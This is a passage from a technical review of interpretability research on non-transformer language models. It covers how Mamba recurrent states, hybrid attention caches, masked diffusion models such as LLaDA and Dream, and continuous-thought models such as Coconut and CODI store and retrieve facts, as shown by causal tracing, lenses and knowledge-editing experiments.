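Z is the sum of the final-layer vectors and h is the hidden state. Multiplying a hidden state by J translates it into the form that the last layer uses, and the model's own output step then converts the result into vocabulary scores. The method for the recurrent state is the same, with s in place of h. Earlier studies used a simpler method that converts an intermediate state into scores without J, which assumes that all layers use the same form.

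They tested the lens on prompts where the model has to work out a concept that is not the answer. For each concept they took its best rank in the vocabulary across all layers, and combined the ranks into a score from 0 to 1. A higher score means that more of the concepts ranked near the top. These are the results for Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters:

| Task | Hidden state | Recurrent state | Both combined |
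|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual prompts | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The recurrent state scored higher than the hidden state on all six tasks. Shuffling its entries before reading it lowered the scores to between 0.02 and 0.16, so its larger size doesn't explain its higher scores. The score for poetry was low even without shuffling. In Mamba-1 and two versions of Mamba-3, the recurrent state scored higher than the hidden state on four or five of the six tasks. In every Mamba model, adding the recurrent state to the hidden state raised the score on at least five tasks.

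Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, had much less success reading the memory of Mamba-130M. The final recurrent states of ten unrelated sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. A classifier trained on such states to recognise grammatical sentences gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. Classifiers that used the outputs at individual tokens did better, but their correlation with the right answers was only about 0.25.

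How the state was read may explain much of the difference, although the models also differed in size. Wagh and Singh averaged the 16 numbers in each channel of the state before training the classifier. If the memory stores values under keys, as in Koren and colleagues' models, this average mixes all the values together. The Jacobian lens uses the entire state and gives most weight to the directions that affect later predictions, so it can detect small differences within a large shared component.

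### How long earlier words stay readable

Wang and Reid also followed concepts from token to token. Given a prompt about what lies across the northern border of the US state with the Space Needle, Mamba-2 correctly answers "Canada". The word "Seattle" isn't in the prompt, but it appeared in the output of both lenses at the end of "Needle". In the recurrent state of layer 28, "Seattle" ranked first from there to the end of the prompt. In the hidden states, it fell out of the top 100 in every layer during "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token.

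A map of hidden states alone would suggest that the information had disappeared between these two positions. But the pattern didn't hold for a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, where "May" appeared in the hidden states near the end of the prompt and never reached the top 100 in the recurrent state.

In a broader test, the researchers used lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words ranked in the top five in at least one layer at the commas in the last quarter of each list. The recurrent states contained 7.5 such words on average in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2 and 5.9 in Mamba-3. These averages are not estimates of total memory, because they depend on how the words are counted. When the researchers read only some of Mamba-1's layers, they found 0.3 words instead of 7.5, and a different counting method gave almost 19 words in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2.

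Pythia's hidden states contained 2.1 words by the first measure. The comparison is less favourable to Mamba than it looks, because a transformer can use attention to retrieve earlier words from their own hidden states and doesn't need to carry the list in its current one.

### Editing what the lens finds

A word can be readable in a state without the model using it, so Wang and Reid edited the states with directions from the lens. One edit swaps how strongly a state points towards two words, such as "Canada" and "Brazil". This can have the opposite of the intended effect if the state already points more towards the new word. A second edit, which they call sign-guarded steering, always moves the state away from the original word and towards the new one.

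The easier test measured only whether the new word entered the top five predictions. The harder one required the model to use the new concept. For instance, if the edit changes an unstated country from Brazil to Mexico, the language in the answer should become Spanish. The edits to the recurrent models in the table changed both kinds of state together.

| Model | New word in top five, exchange | New word in top five, steering | Correct new answer, exchange |
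|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 85 of 446 | 426 of 446 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 114 of 335 | 333 of 335 | 7 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 207 of 728 | 677 of 728 | 6 of 90 |
| Pythia | 242 of 399 | 298 of 399 | 5 of 90 |

Steering was very good at making the models name a concept, but the edits being compared changed the states by different amounts. On the harder test, steering often made the model output the edited concept instead of the answer that depends on it. In Mamba-3, steering the recurrent state alone produced the right new answer in 16 of 90 cases, and steering both kinds of state produced it in none. The models' limited ability explains part of the failure, since the three Mamba models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 original questions correctly without any edit.

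Another experiment casts doubt on whether the readable content matters. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the lens's directions at a time from Mamba-2's recurrent states in the middle half of the network. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The model may have used other copies of the information, or the lens's directions may play little part in these answers.

These edits also applied at every position in the prompt so, unlike a patch limited to the words "its northern border", they don't test whether the model needed "Seattle" in its memory while processing those words.

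### Hybrid models with recurrence and attention

Many recent models are hybrids that combine recurrent layers with some attention layers. The attention layers keep a KV cache, which holds a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token. A hybrid can therefore store information about earlier text in the KV cache as well as in its hidden states and recurrent states.

Wang and Reid included one hybrid, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, but their readout omits its attention cache, so the readout figures don't measure how much the whole model retains. Its recurrent states contained 3.1 earlier list words, fewer than in any pure Mamba model they tested. Adding the recurrent state to the hidden state improved recovery on four of six tasks. Steering put the new word in the top five in all 621 trials, but the exchange gave the correct new answer in only 15 of 90.

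Experiments on other hybrids suggest that the omission is serious. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B on a text, then kept only the attention cache or only the recurrent state before asking a question. With the cache alone, the models retained 64 to 98% of their usual accuracy at looking up items. With the recurrent state alone, accuracy fell to zero. When the models had to follow an instruction about which language to answer in, they retained 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy with the recurrent state alone and about 1% with the cache alone. After reading "Answer only in French", a model with only the cache could name French as the requested language but replied in English.

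Removing either the cache or the recurrent state creates a condition that does not occur in normal use. The researchers therefore also combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer had the value from the first text and was in the language of the second.

The recurrent state alone also produced false memories. After a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models often reported that the list had included "sleep". A list with "sunflower" and "moonlight" led them to report "sunlight". The state apparently kept the meanings and parts of the words but not which parts belonged together.

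Two studies that disabled model components found that attention is important for retrieval. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) found that RecurrentGemma and Jamba retrieve almost perfectly with as few as 15% of their attention heads, and not at all without attention. It concludes that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found that in Qwen3.5, disabling attention did more harm to answering questions from a text, while disabling the recurrent layers did more harm to predicting ordinary text.

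Recurrence plays a larger role in two-step questions. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) used stories in which a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in some place, so a model has to identify Alice before it can locate the ball. They copied the hidden state at the last token from one story into another. In the first story, the fact in row 14 placed Alice in the office. They arranged the second story so that different kinds of copied information would lead to different answers.

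| If the copied state mainly carries | The model should favour |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | Office, Alice's place in the first story |
| The name "Alice" | Garden, Alice's place in the second story |
| A pointer to row 14 | Kitchen, the place in row 14 of the second story |

In two hybrids, Nemotron-H and Granite-H, the answer "garden" gained most when the researchers copied the state just before the last attention layer, and "office" gained most when they copied it after that layer. The hidden state thus carried the name "Alice" up to the attention layer, which used it to look up her location. Exchanging the outputs of selected recurrent layers shifted the lookup partly to another person, so those layers helped carry the name. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) similarly concludes that, in hybrids with two types of recurrent layer, recurrence builds the query and attention performs the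 lookup.

The name had more influence than the row number, but the copied state seems to have included a pointer to the row as well. When Kale and colleagues moved Alice to a different place in the second story, that place ranked first among seven candidates in 86% of cases in Nemotron-H, compared with 14% by chance. In a test that separated Alice from the original row number, the rate was 39%.

Some hybrids could also look up a fact in recurrent memory after the last attention layer. When Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the memories of the remaining recurrent layers, the odds of the corresponding answer rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in four of the seven hybrids tested. The models looked up the new fact by the name in it, not by its row in the story.

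## Masked diffusion models that recompute every position at each step

Masked diffusion models keep a separate hidden state at every position, as an ordinary transformer does, and have no recurrent state. But they recompute all of these hidden states each time they fill in part of the answer. Most tracing of such models has used LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two openly available models about the size of Llama-3-8B.

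### Filling in masks step by step

Instead of predicting the next token, a masked diffusion model learns to restore hidden tokens from the ones that remain visible. For each training text, the training program draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a special mask token with probability t. With ten tokens and t = 0.3, about three become masks. The model predicts all of them at once, and training minimises

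L = −E[ (1/t) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_t) ]

where x_t is the partly masked text and i runs over the masked positions. Texts with a low t contain few masks and would otherwise count for little, so dividing by t evens out their weight.

Masked diffusion models lack the causal mask of GPT-type models, so every position can attend to every other, including later ones. The causal mask is unrelated to the mask token.

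To generate an answer, the model starts with the prompt and a block of masks. At each step it predicts a token for every mask, fills in the most probable predictions, and leaves the other masks for later steps. In this made-up example, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the model fills one of three masks per step.

| Step | First mask | Second mask | Third mask | Filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
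| 1 | Paris (0.60) | comma (0.55) | France (0.70) | France |
| 2 | Paris (0.85) | comma (0.95) | – | comma |
| 3 | Paris (0.97) | – | – | Paris |

"France" comes last in the sentence, but the model fills it in first, which then makes "Paris" more probable. In the basic procedure, the model carries only the partly filled text from one step to the next. It discards its hidden states and computes new ones from that text.

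### What changes for tracing

A masked diffusion model predicts the answer at a mask rather than at the last token of the prompt, so information about the subject has to reach that mask.

Without a causal mask, text after the subject can also change the subject's own state. In LLaDA, the state at "Tower" can change from the first layer onwards if "The Eiffel Tower" is followed by "was built in" instead of "is in", or if the number of masks at the end changes. So two prompts that begin with the same words no longer have identical states at those words, and a patch there can have an effect.

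Each denoising step produces a new set of hidden states, so a twelve-token input in a 32-layer model has 384 states per step and 3,072 over eight steps.

Masked positions start with no content of their own, since every mask has the same embedding. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) studied what information the model adds there. They trained small transformers without MLPs, some to predict the next token and some to fill in masks. They then tested them on induction, finding an earlier occurrence of the current context and copying what followed it. Each test text consisted of 256 random tokens and an exact repeat, with some tokens masked in one copy.

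A GPT-type model can use the visible current token to search for the earlier occurrence, but a mask gives no such clue. The diffusion models solved this in two steps. In the first layer, one attention head copied information about the token to the left into the masked position, and another did the same for the token to the right. Heads in the second layer then found the place in the other copy with the same neighbours and raised the score of the token there. In the two-layer models, repetition increased the log-probability of the correct token by 4.13 nats when the intact copy came first and by 4.07 when it came second. (A gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.)

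After the first layer, the state at a mask thus mostly encodes information about its neighbours, and patching the state replaces that information. Access to both sides also explains the diffusion models' advantage on this task. With four visible neighbours on the left and none on the right, the diffusion models scored 2.23 nats and the ordinary models scored 3.46. With neighbours on both sides, the diffusion models scored 4.39.

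Catruna and Radoi also found information present throughout the text. After the first attention layer, a linear classifier could estimate the share of masked tokens in the whole text from the state at one position, masked or visible. They copied the direction that encodes this share from a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one, at a single position. On average, this moved the model's uncertainty about the masked token 40% of the way to its level in the heavily masked run, with a range of 13 to 88% across six models. They expected a partial effect because later layers can recompute the true share from the other positions. The assumption that relevant information sits at few positions fails for this quantity, even in models with two or three layers.

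### The early site with noise on the subject

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested whether factual recall still has an identifiable place in such a model by comparing LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. The models in each pair have the same number of layers and similar numbers of parameters. For each model, the study used those of Meng and colleagues' 1,209 known facts that the model answered correctly, and added noise to the subject's embeddings as in the original experiment.

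For the diffusion models, they appended eight mask tokens to the prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first one. One mask would have been enough for these one-token answers, but a longer block resembles the input during normal generation. They ran only one denoising step per patch, so that the effect of restoring one layer would not mix with what later steps compute. Their maps therefore describe the first step of generation.

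LLaDA and Dream had the same two sites as Llama and Qwen. The early site was again at the last subject token, in the early to middle layers, and the late site was at the first mask, where these models predict the answer. Two other methods found the same early site. One estimated the effect of each MLP output with gradients, and the other set MLP outputs to zero in windows of ten layers. Their rankings of the layers at the last subject token correlated with the ranking from tracing at 0.90 to 0.98.

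The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models, however. Peaks tend to be higher for facts that a model is confident about, so the researchers grouped the facts by the probability of the answer in the clean run and compared models within each group. These are four of the nine groups, with the peak at the early site as a percentage of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs:

| Clean probability of the answer | Llama | LLaDA | Qwen | Dream |
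|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78 | 14 | 77 | 35 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 68 | 20 | 74 | 46 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

Across all nine groups, LLaDA's peak was 18 to 57% as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41 to 72% as high as Qwen's. Differences in confidence can't explain these lower peaks. The researchers conclude that recall in the diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions. This is plausible, but the peak at one token could also be low because the other tokens of the name, which still carry noise, interfere more when attention runs in both directions.

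### What LLaDA and Dream imply about reading order

Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that left-to-right language modelling creates the early site. LLaDA is the better test of this idea because its developers trained it from scratch to fill in masks rather than to predict text strictly from left to right. Its peak is still at the last subject token, so left-to-right training is not necessary for the site to appear there.

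Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5's trained weights and continued training with a form of masked prediction close to next-token prediction, so Dream could have inherited the site. Like Qwen, Dream also has a smaller effect of early attention at the subject, which suggests that at least some of Qwen's organisation survived. Dream shows that the site can persist after a model gains attention in both directions, but it gives little evidence about how the site arises.

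The hypothesis may still hold in a weaker form, with left-to-right training as one reason, but not the only one, that recall concentrates at the end of the name. LLaDA, which was not trained left to right, has the lowest peaks relative to its partner, Llama. But the two models also learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reading order.

A smaller pair of models gives some support to the weaker version. GPT-2 medium has its strongest effect at the last subject token, whereas DiffuGPT-m, a 355-million-parameter diffusion model built from it, has its strongest effect at the first. In this case, the peak moved within the name once the model could attend in both directions. The other two diffusion models that the researchers added, LLaDA-1.5 and DiffuLLaMA, kept the peak at the last token.

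The causal mask can't explain LLaDA's preference for the last token, since "Space" can attend to "Needle" there too.

### The relation's wording in the subject's state

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* applied causal tracing to LLaDA by masking the subject instead of adding noise. The clean run masked only the object, while the corrupted run masked both the subject and the object. A mask is a normal input for such a model, so this corruption avoids the unfamiliar embeddings that noise creates.

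Masking a four-token name in a short prompt also greatly increases the share of masked tokens. Catruna and Radoi's small models represented this share at every position and used it in their predictions. If LLaDA does the same, part of the difference between the two runs comes from the amount of masking rather than the subject's identity. Adding noise to the subject instead leaves the number of masks unchanged.

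The researchers restored all the subject's tokens together. When they restored the output of one attention step or one MLP at a time, only the attention step in the first layer (layer 0) had a large effect, recovering about 0.24 of the gap. No single MLP in the layer ranges they examined recovered more than about 0.03. They then restricted where the subject's tokens could attend in layer 0.

| Subject tokens in layer 0 could attend to | Indirect effect | Share of the full layer-0 attention effect |
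|---|---|---|
| Relation tokens only | 0.199 | 84% |
| Other subject tokens only | 0.049 | 21% |
| Themselves only | 0.008 | 3% |
| Masks only | −0.008 | 0% |

Most of this layer's effect therefore came from attention to the words that express the relation, such as "is in". The 84% is a share of 0.238, so these connections alone recovered about a fifth of the total gap.

Larger combinations recovered much more. Restoring layers 0 to 8 together gave an indirect effect of 0.936. Restoring the attention output of layer 0 and the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 8 gave 0.943, while restoring those MLP outputs alone gave 0.781. The researchers infer that attention first writes the relation's wording into the subject's positions, and that the early MLPs then use this combined state to look up the fact.

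The result for layers 0 to 8 is partly due to the design. The two inputs differ only at the subject, so restoring all the subject's states from the first layer on removes most of the corruption. The 0.781 figure is more informative because it comes from MLP outputs alone. But those outputs come from the clean run, where layer 0 had already added the relation, so they can't separate the effect of the lookup from the effect of that earlier step.

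A retrieval experiment in the same paper tests more directly whether the subject's state contains the relation. The researchers built a collection of short texts that each stated one fact, with four facts per entity. To find the text that answered a question, they compared the state at the entity's name in the question with the states at the names in the texts. When they subtracted what layer 0 had added from the relation's words, the method still found the right entity every time, but it chose among that entity's four facts no better than chance. Substituting the contribution of a different relation shifted the choice towards that relation. The state at the name evidently contained information about both the entity and the relation in the question.

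### From the subject to the mask

Restoring windows of ten layers produced two peaks at the subject in LLaDA, one in layers 0 to 8 and one in layers 18 to 25. The researchers describe the later peak as an artefact of stacking layers in a window, because no single MLP there had much effect. By that argument, the early MLP peak would also be an artefact, since the individual MLPs there had equally small effects.

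Other experiments separate the two more clearly. Restoring only the MLP outputs of layers 0 to 8 recovered 0.917 of the gap, compared with 0.207 for layers 18 to 25. The researchers also restored the complete states in one range while holding the other at its corrupted values.

| Restored at the subject | Held at corrupted values | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0 to 8 | – | 0.946 |
| Layers 0 to 8 | Layers 18 to 25 | 0.019 |
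| Layers 18 to 25 | – | 1.012 |
| Layers 18 to 25 | Layers 0 to 8 | 1.012 |

They conclude that the early layers retrieve the fact and the later ones transmit it. The result in the last row was almost certain, because restoring a complete state at layer 18 replaces whatever the earlier layers did at that position. The second row is more informative about timing. If the answer had already been transferred from the subject to the mask position before layer 18, corrupting the subject's states after that point would have had little effect.

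A layer-by-layer comparison fits this. From about layer 1 to layer 24, restoring the subject's states at a single layer recovered roughly 0.7 to 0.9 of the gap, while restoring the masked position recovered almost nothing. The two effects crossed between layers 25 and 28, and in the last layers only the masked position mattered. Dream had a similar progression. In both models, information about the answer stays at the subject through most of the layers, as it does in ordinary transformers.

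A reversed version of the experiment showed the object and masked the subject in the middle of the sentence. The strong effect in the early layers was now at the object's position, above 0.9 for complete states, and in the last layers it moved to the masked subject's position. A GPT-type model can't use the object to predict the subject in the same sentence, because the object comes after the blank. In LLaDA, the position with the strong early effect depends on which entity is visible rather than on which comes first.

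### One location with different contents

Both tracing studies place recall in the early layers at the subject, but the sizes of their effects are very different. The study that used noise found peaks between 14 and 49% for LLaDA at the last subject token, depending on confidence. The study that used masking recovered 70 to 90% by restoring one layer's states at every token of the name. This suggests that LLaDA spreads its information about a subject over several tokens of the name. The studies also used different corruption methods and prompts, so this remains an inference until one experiment compares restoring a single token with restoring all of them.

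Only the masking study examined what the states contain. Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the state at the end of a name holds many attributes, regardless of which one the rest of the prompt calls for. In LLaDA, the state at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in" can already reflect that the prompt calls for a location. Two heat maps could therefore peak in the same cell even though one model stores a general description of the tower there and the other stores a partial answer to a specific question.

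Adding noise to the subject can't distinguish these cases, because the relation is intact in both the clean and the corrupted run, and a patch copies the whole state, including anything the relation has added. A better test would keep the subject, change only the relation, and then patch the subject's state. If the relation comes after the subject, the effect in a GPT-type model must be zero. In LLaDA, the effect would measure how much information about the relation the subject's state carries to the answer.

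Editing experiments also suggest that the last subject token is less special than in GPT-type models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* compared edits at the first and last subject tokens of LLaDA. On the edited prompt, the model ranked the new answer above the old one in 97.5% of cases after first-token edits and 98.2% after last-token edits. On paraphrases, the rates were 67.6% and 82.1%. The paper suggests that later tokens of the name gather somewhat more context, although all of them can see the relation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found a larger difference even without paraphrasing, with success rates of 68% at the first token and 95% at the last in LLaDA-1.5. Its test was stricter because the model had to generate the new answer, not just rank it above the old one.

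### Why edits fail on longer answers

ROME and MEMIT change an MLP so that a key from the subject produces a new value. To change Lionel Messi's team to "Inter Miami" in a diffusion model, they place two masks after the prompt and search for a value that makes the model predict "Inter" at the first mask and "Miami" at the second, while both are still masked. During generation, the model fills in one word first and must then predict the other from a partly filled answer, which was not used in fitting the edit.

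Autoregressive transformers don't have this problem. An edit for "Inter Miami" is fitted with "Miami" following "Inter", as the model will generate it, and the causal mask keeps the subject's state unchanged as tokens are added to the answer.

The researchers tested answers of one to four tokens, with 200 facts for each length and pair of models. The table includes their correction, which fits the edit to partly filled answers as well. The numbers are percentages of edits for which the model produced the complete new answer.

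| Tokens in the answer | Llama | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | – | 100 | 97 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

The usual editing benchmark, CounterFact, hides this failure because about 98% of its new answers are single tokens.

Filling in a correct first token can break an edit, so an early wrong token doesn't explain every failure. The researchers tested this on edits for which LLaDA predicted every token correctly with all masks in place. They filled in the correct first token and checked the remaining predictions. At least one became wrong in 33% of cases for two-token answers and in 53% for four-token answers. Most failures in actual generation also got only part of the answer wrong. For the new answer "trance", LLaDA might produce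 "dance", which keeps the second token but loses the first.

The correction repeatedly reveals a random number of answer tokens at random positions and adjusts the value so that the model predicts the rest. It needs more rounds of fitting than the original method, but the extra rounds explain only a small part of the gain. LLaDA reached 73% on four-token answers with the correction, compared with 39% after the same number of rounds on fully masked answers alone.

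The choice of revealed positions also mattered. For three-token answers, LLaDA reached 76% with random positions but only 58.5% when the researchers always revealed the tokens from left to right. An edit seems to need to cover many combinations of filled and masked positions, since the model may complete the answer in any order. Yet partly filled states cause trouble in any order. Even when LLaDA was forced to generate from left to right, the uncorrected edits succeeded in only 25% of cases for four-token answers.

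The correction changes only how the researchers choose the value. They still take the key from the fully masked input, even though the subject's state, and therefore the key, can change as the model fills in the answer. This may be one reason a gap to the ordinary models remains.

### Fitting edits to several versions of a question

A paraphrase can also change the key if the relation's wording becomes part of the subject's state, and an edit that responds to the original key may then respond only weakly. Reversing the question changes more, because the visible entity is now the object. For example, after an edit that makes Paris the capital of England, the reverse question is "Which country has Paris as its capital?"

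For this reason, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* fits each edit to several masked versions of one sentence. Some hide only the object. Others also hide 40% or 70% of the relation's tokens or add phrases such as "According to records" around the sentence. A second group shows the new object and hides the subject. For each direction, the method averages the keys over all versions and searches for one value that works in all of them.

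The table compares this with simpler edits on a benchmark that includes reverse questions. It gives the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the edited answer.

| Edit | LLaDA: paraphrase | LLaDA: reverse | Dream: paraphrase | Dream: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.4 | – | 20.3 |
| Forward only | 73.0 | 22.5 | 88.4 | 20.1 |
| Both directions | 65.5 | 42.0 | 87.5 | 73.0 |
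| Both directions, relation partly masked | 84.6 | 63.2 | 96.3 | 83.6 |

Bidirectional attention did not make a forward edit work in reverse. The model could use the object as a key, but the edit had changed nothing for that key. The larger number of versions doesn't explain the improvement in the last row, since LLaDA still reached 82.2% and 63.8% with only as many versions as the row above.

They measured how strongly a question activates an edit with the formula

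α(k) = (k_avgᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k_avgᵀ C⁻¹ k_avg)

where k is the key that the question produces, k_avg is the averaged key of the edit, and C describes the keys that the layer usually receives, as in ROME. If k equals k_avg, α is 1 and the edit takes full effect. For reverse questions, the average α was 0.08 with a forward edit, 0.56 after they added the reverse direction, and 0.61 with all versions. Unrelated subjects stayed at about 0.03.

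For paraphrases, α rose only from 0.61 to 0.62, although the effect on the answer more than doubled. The key was already similar enough, so most of the gain must have come from a value that works under more wordings. The measurements therefore support the role of the key well for reverse questions, but less well for paraphrases.

The two remedies address different changes in the input, so the researchers combined them. They tested LLaDA on 2,272 questions that it had answered wrongly before the edit. The model answered freely, and partly correct answers earned half a point. For rephrased questions, the average score rose from 0.187 with several masked versions alone to 0.352 when partly revealed answers were added, but 56% of the answers were still completely wrong.

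### The denoising step as a third coordinate

Both tracing studies examined a single pass, so their maps don't show how effects vary by denoising step. Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) included the step in *TimeROME-DLM*. They added noise to the subject throughout an eight-step run of LLaDA, restored clean states at one layer and one step, and measured how much the log-probability of the answer rose at later steps. The effect was concentrated in layers 8 to 19 at the second and third steps.

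From this they conclude that the peak at a token position disappears in diffusion models and that a denoising step takes its place. Their experiment can't support the first claim, because they patched all the subject's tokens together and their map has no axis for token positions. The map is also an average over only eight facts. The noise study, which patched tokens separately, found the peak at the last subject token.

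Early patches may also have larger effects partly because of how the measurement works. LLaDA passes only text from one step to the next, so a patch can influence later steps only by changing a token that the model fills in. Early in the run, most of the answer is still open, and a changed token can affect many later predictions. Near the end, there is little left to change, and a patch at the last step has no later steps to affect. The map therefore measures a state's influence on the rest of the run rather than its effect on the answer in a single pass.

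Yao and colleagues also used their tracing results to choose a layer for suppressing facts, and found that the edit needed to act at every step. It then lowered the log-probability of the unwanted answers by 83 nats, compared with 32 nats when it acted only at the third step. The model may fill in an answer token at any step, so an edit at only one step misses the tokens filled in at the others. Editing at every step was far from selective, however, and also took about 54 nats off the log-probability of facts that the model should have kept.

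Steps can differ in more than the values of their states. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) studies a Google DeepMind model that starts from random tokens instead of masks and can revise any of them at every step. It passes the next step the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the embeddings of likely tokens. A normal run takes about 12 to 16 steps.

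DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to give the answer before the reasoning. At the third step, the model split its probability between a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and a one-digit answer. A second digit would shift every later word one position to the right, so the same position had substantial probabilities for two different words, one from each version of the sentence. At the fourth step, the model settled on one digit and predicted 9. After filling in the reasoning, it changed the answer to 8, which is correct.

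Positions are difficult to match between two prompts when names have different lengths. In these models, the problem also arises within a single run, since position 20 at the third step may correspond to position 19 at the fourth. In another example, the model predicted the word "bracket" at many neighbouring positions before the word's final position was fixed.

A position can also hold a token that doesn't appear in the final text. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some successful runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to compute the following terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". A patch at that position would act on the digit at one step and on "Gold" a few steps later.

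## Continuous thoughts that take positions but emit no tokens

Some models that reason before they answer have positions where they produce no token and instead use a hidden state, called a continuous thought, as the next input. Unlike masked diffusion models, they compute each state only once, so researchers can patch these positions in the usual way. However, no word indicates what the state should contain.

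### How Coconut and CODI replace written steps

Language models often solve multi-step problems better if they first write out their reasoning, called chain-of-thought. In an example from *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026), Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written steps for her total time are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The model converts each final-layer vector into one word, and no other information from the vector enters the next input.

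Coconut, from 2024, and CODI, from 2025, skip the conversion into words. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, describe both methods with two equations, slightly simplified here:

h_t = F(x, e_1, …, e_t)

e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

Here x is the question, e_t is the input at thought t, and F is the transformer, which returns the final-layer vector at the last position. The function g leaves this vector unchanged in Coconut, while in CODI it is a small trained two-layer network. The thoughts sit between a start marker and an end marker, and the model then answers in words. The number of thoughts is fixed in advance, usually at six.

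Coconut's training starts with a model that writes out every step, then replaces the written steps with thoughts in stages. For Carmen's question, "10 × 3 = 30" would disappear first, and by the last stage the model goes straight from the thoughts to "70". Training scores only the remaining words, so the thoughts have no targets of their own.

CODI trains one network in two roles. As the teacher, it writes out the steps and the answer. As the student, it produces thoughts and then the answer. Training minimises

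L = L_teacher + L_student + |h_teacher − h_student|

The first two terms penalise wrong words in each role. The third is the distance between the two hidden states just before the answer, and training on it changes only the student's state. The student therefore learns to reach the state that written reasoning would have produced, but it can use the six thoughts in any way that leads to that state.

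### How a patch spreads from one thought to the next

Continuous thoughts are easy to match by index between runs because every run has the same number of them. But if one question takes two steps and another takes five, thought 3 may compute something different in each.

A patch at a continuous thought can spread through attention and through the next input. In an ordinary transformer, a patch affects the next input only if it changes the chosen token. In Coconut and CODI, the final vector at one thought becomes the input to the next, so even a small change carries over. Restoring thought 1 therefore also changes thoughts 2 to 6, whereas restoring thought 6 leaves the first five corrupted, and the answer position can still attend to them. This makes early thoughts look more important in patching experiments, even if all six hold the same information.

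### A two-step calculation modulo 50

The most detailed patching study uses a very small model. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model with six thoughts on calculations modulo 50, where only the remainder after division by 50 counts. The two-step version has three inputs:

s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1 (mod 50)

s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 (mod 50)

With inputs 6, 9 and 7 and arithmetic modulo 50, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, so the intermediate value s_2 is 5. The second step gives the answer, 5 × 7 + 1 = 36. Liang and Pan corrupted a run by doubling one input. If 9 becomes 18, the intermediate value changes to 9 and the answer to 14. A successful patch changes the answer back to 36.

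The intermediate value was decodable at all six thoughts. Converting the hidden states into vocabulary scores gave the correct value an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71, depending on the thought. Linear classifiers trained on the states were almost always right. A map based on decoding alone would therefore mark every thought.

Patching identified far fewer positions. The table shows results from three tests: how much accuracy returned when a position was restored after x_2 was corrupted, how often a state copied from another problem made the model give that problem's answer, and how accurate the model was when the answer position could read only the inputs and one of these positions.

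| Position | Accuracy recovered by restoring it | Answer changed to the other problem's | Accuracy when only this position is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 100% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | about 80% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | about 70% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 3 | 0% | – | 94% |
| Thought 4 | 0% | – | 80% |
| Thought 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | – | 0% | 4% |

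The copying test used pairs of problems with the same x_3 but different intermediate values. When the model's answer switched to the other problem's answer, the copied state must have supplied the other problem's intermediate value. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the intermediate value than decoding provides.

The model handles the last input, x_3, differently. When Liang and Pan corrupted x_3, restoring the thoughts recovered nothing, while restoring the answer position after the second layer recovered 100%. Several attention heads at the answer position also attended strongly to x_3. The model thus computes s_2 at the start marker and the thoughts, copies x_3 directly from the question, and combines the two just before it answers.

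### Why blocking attention points to more thoughts

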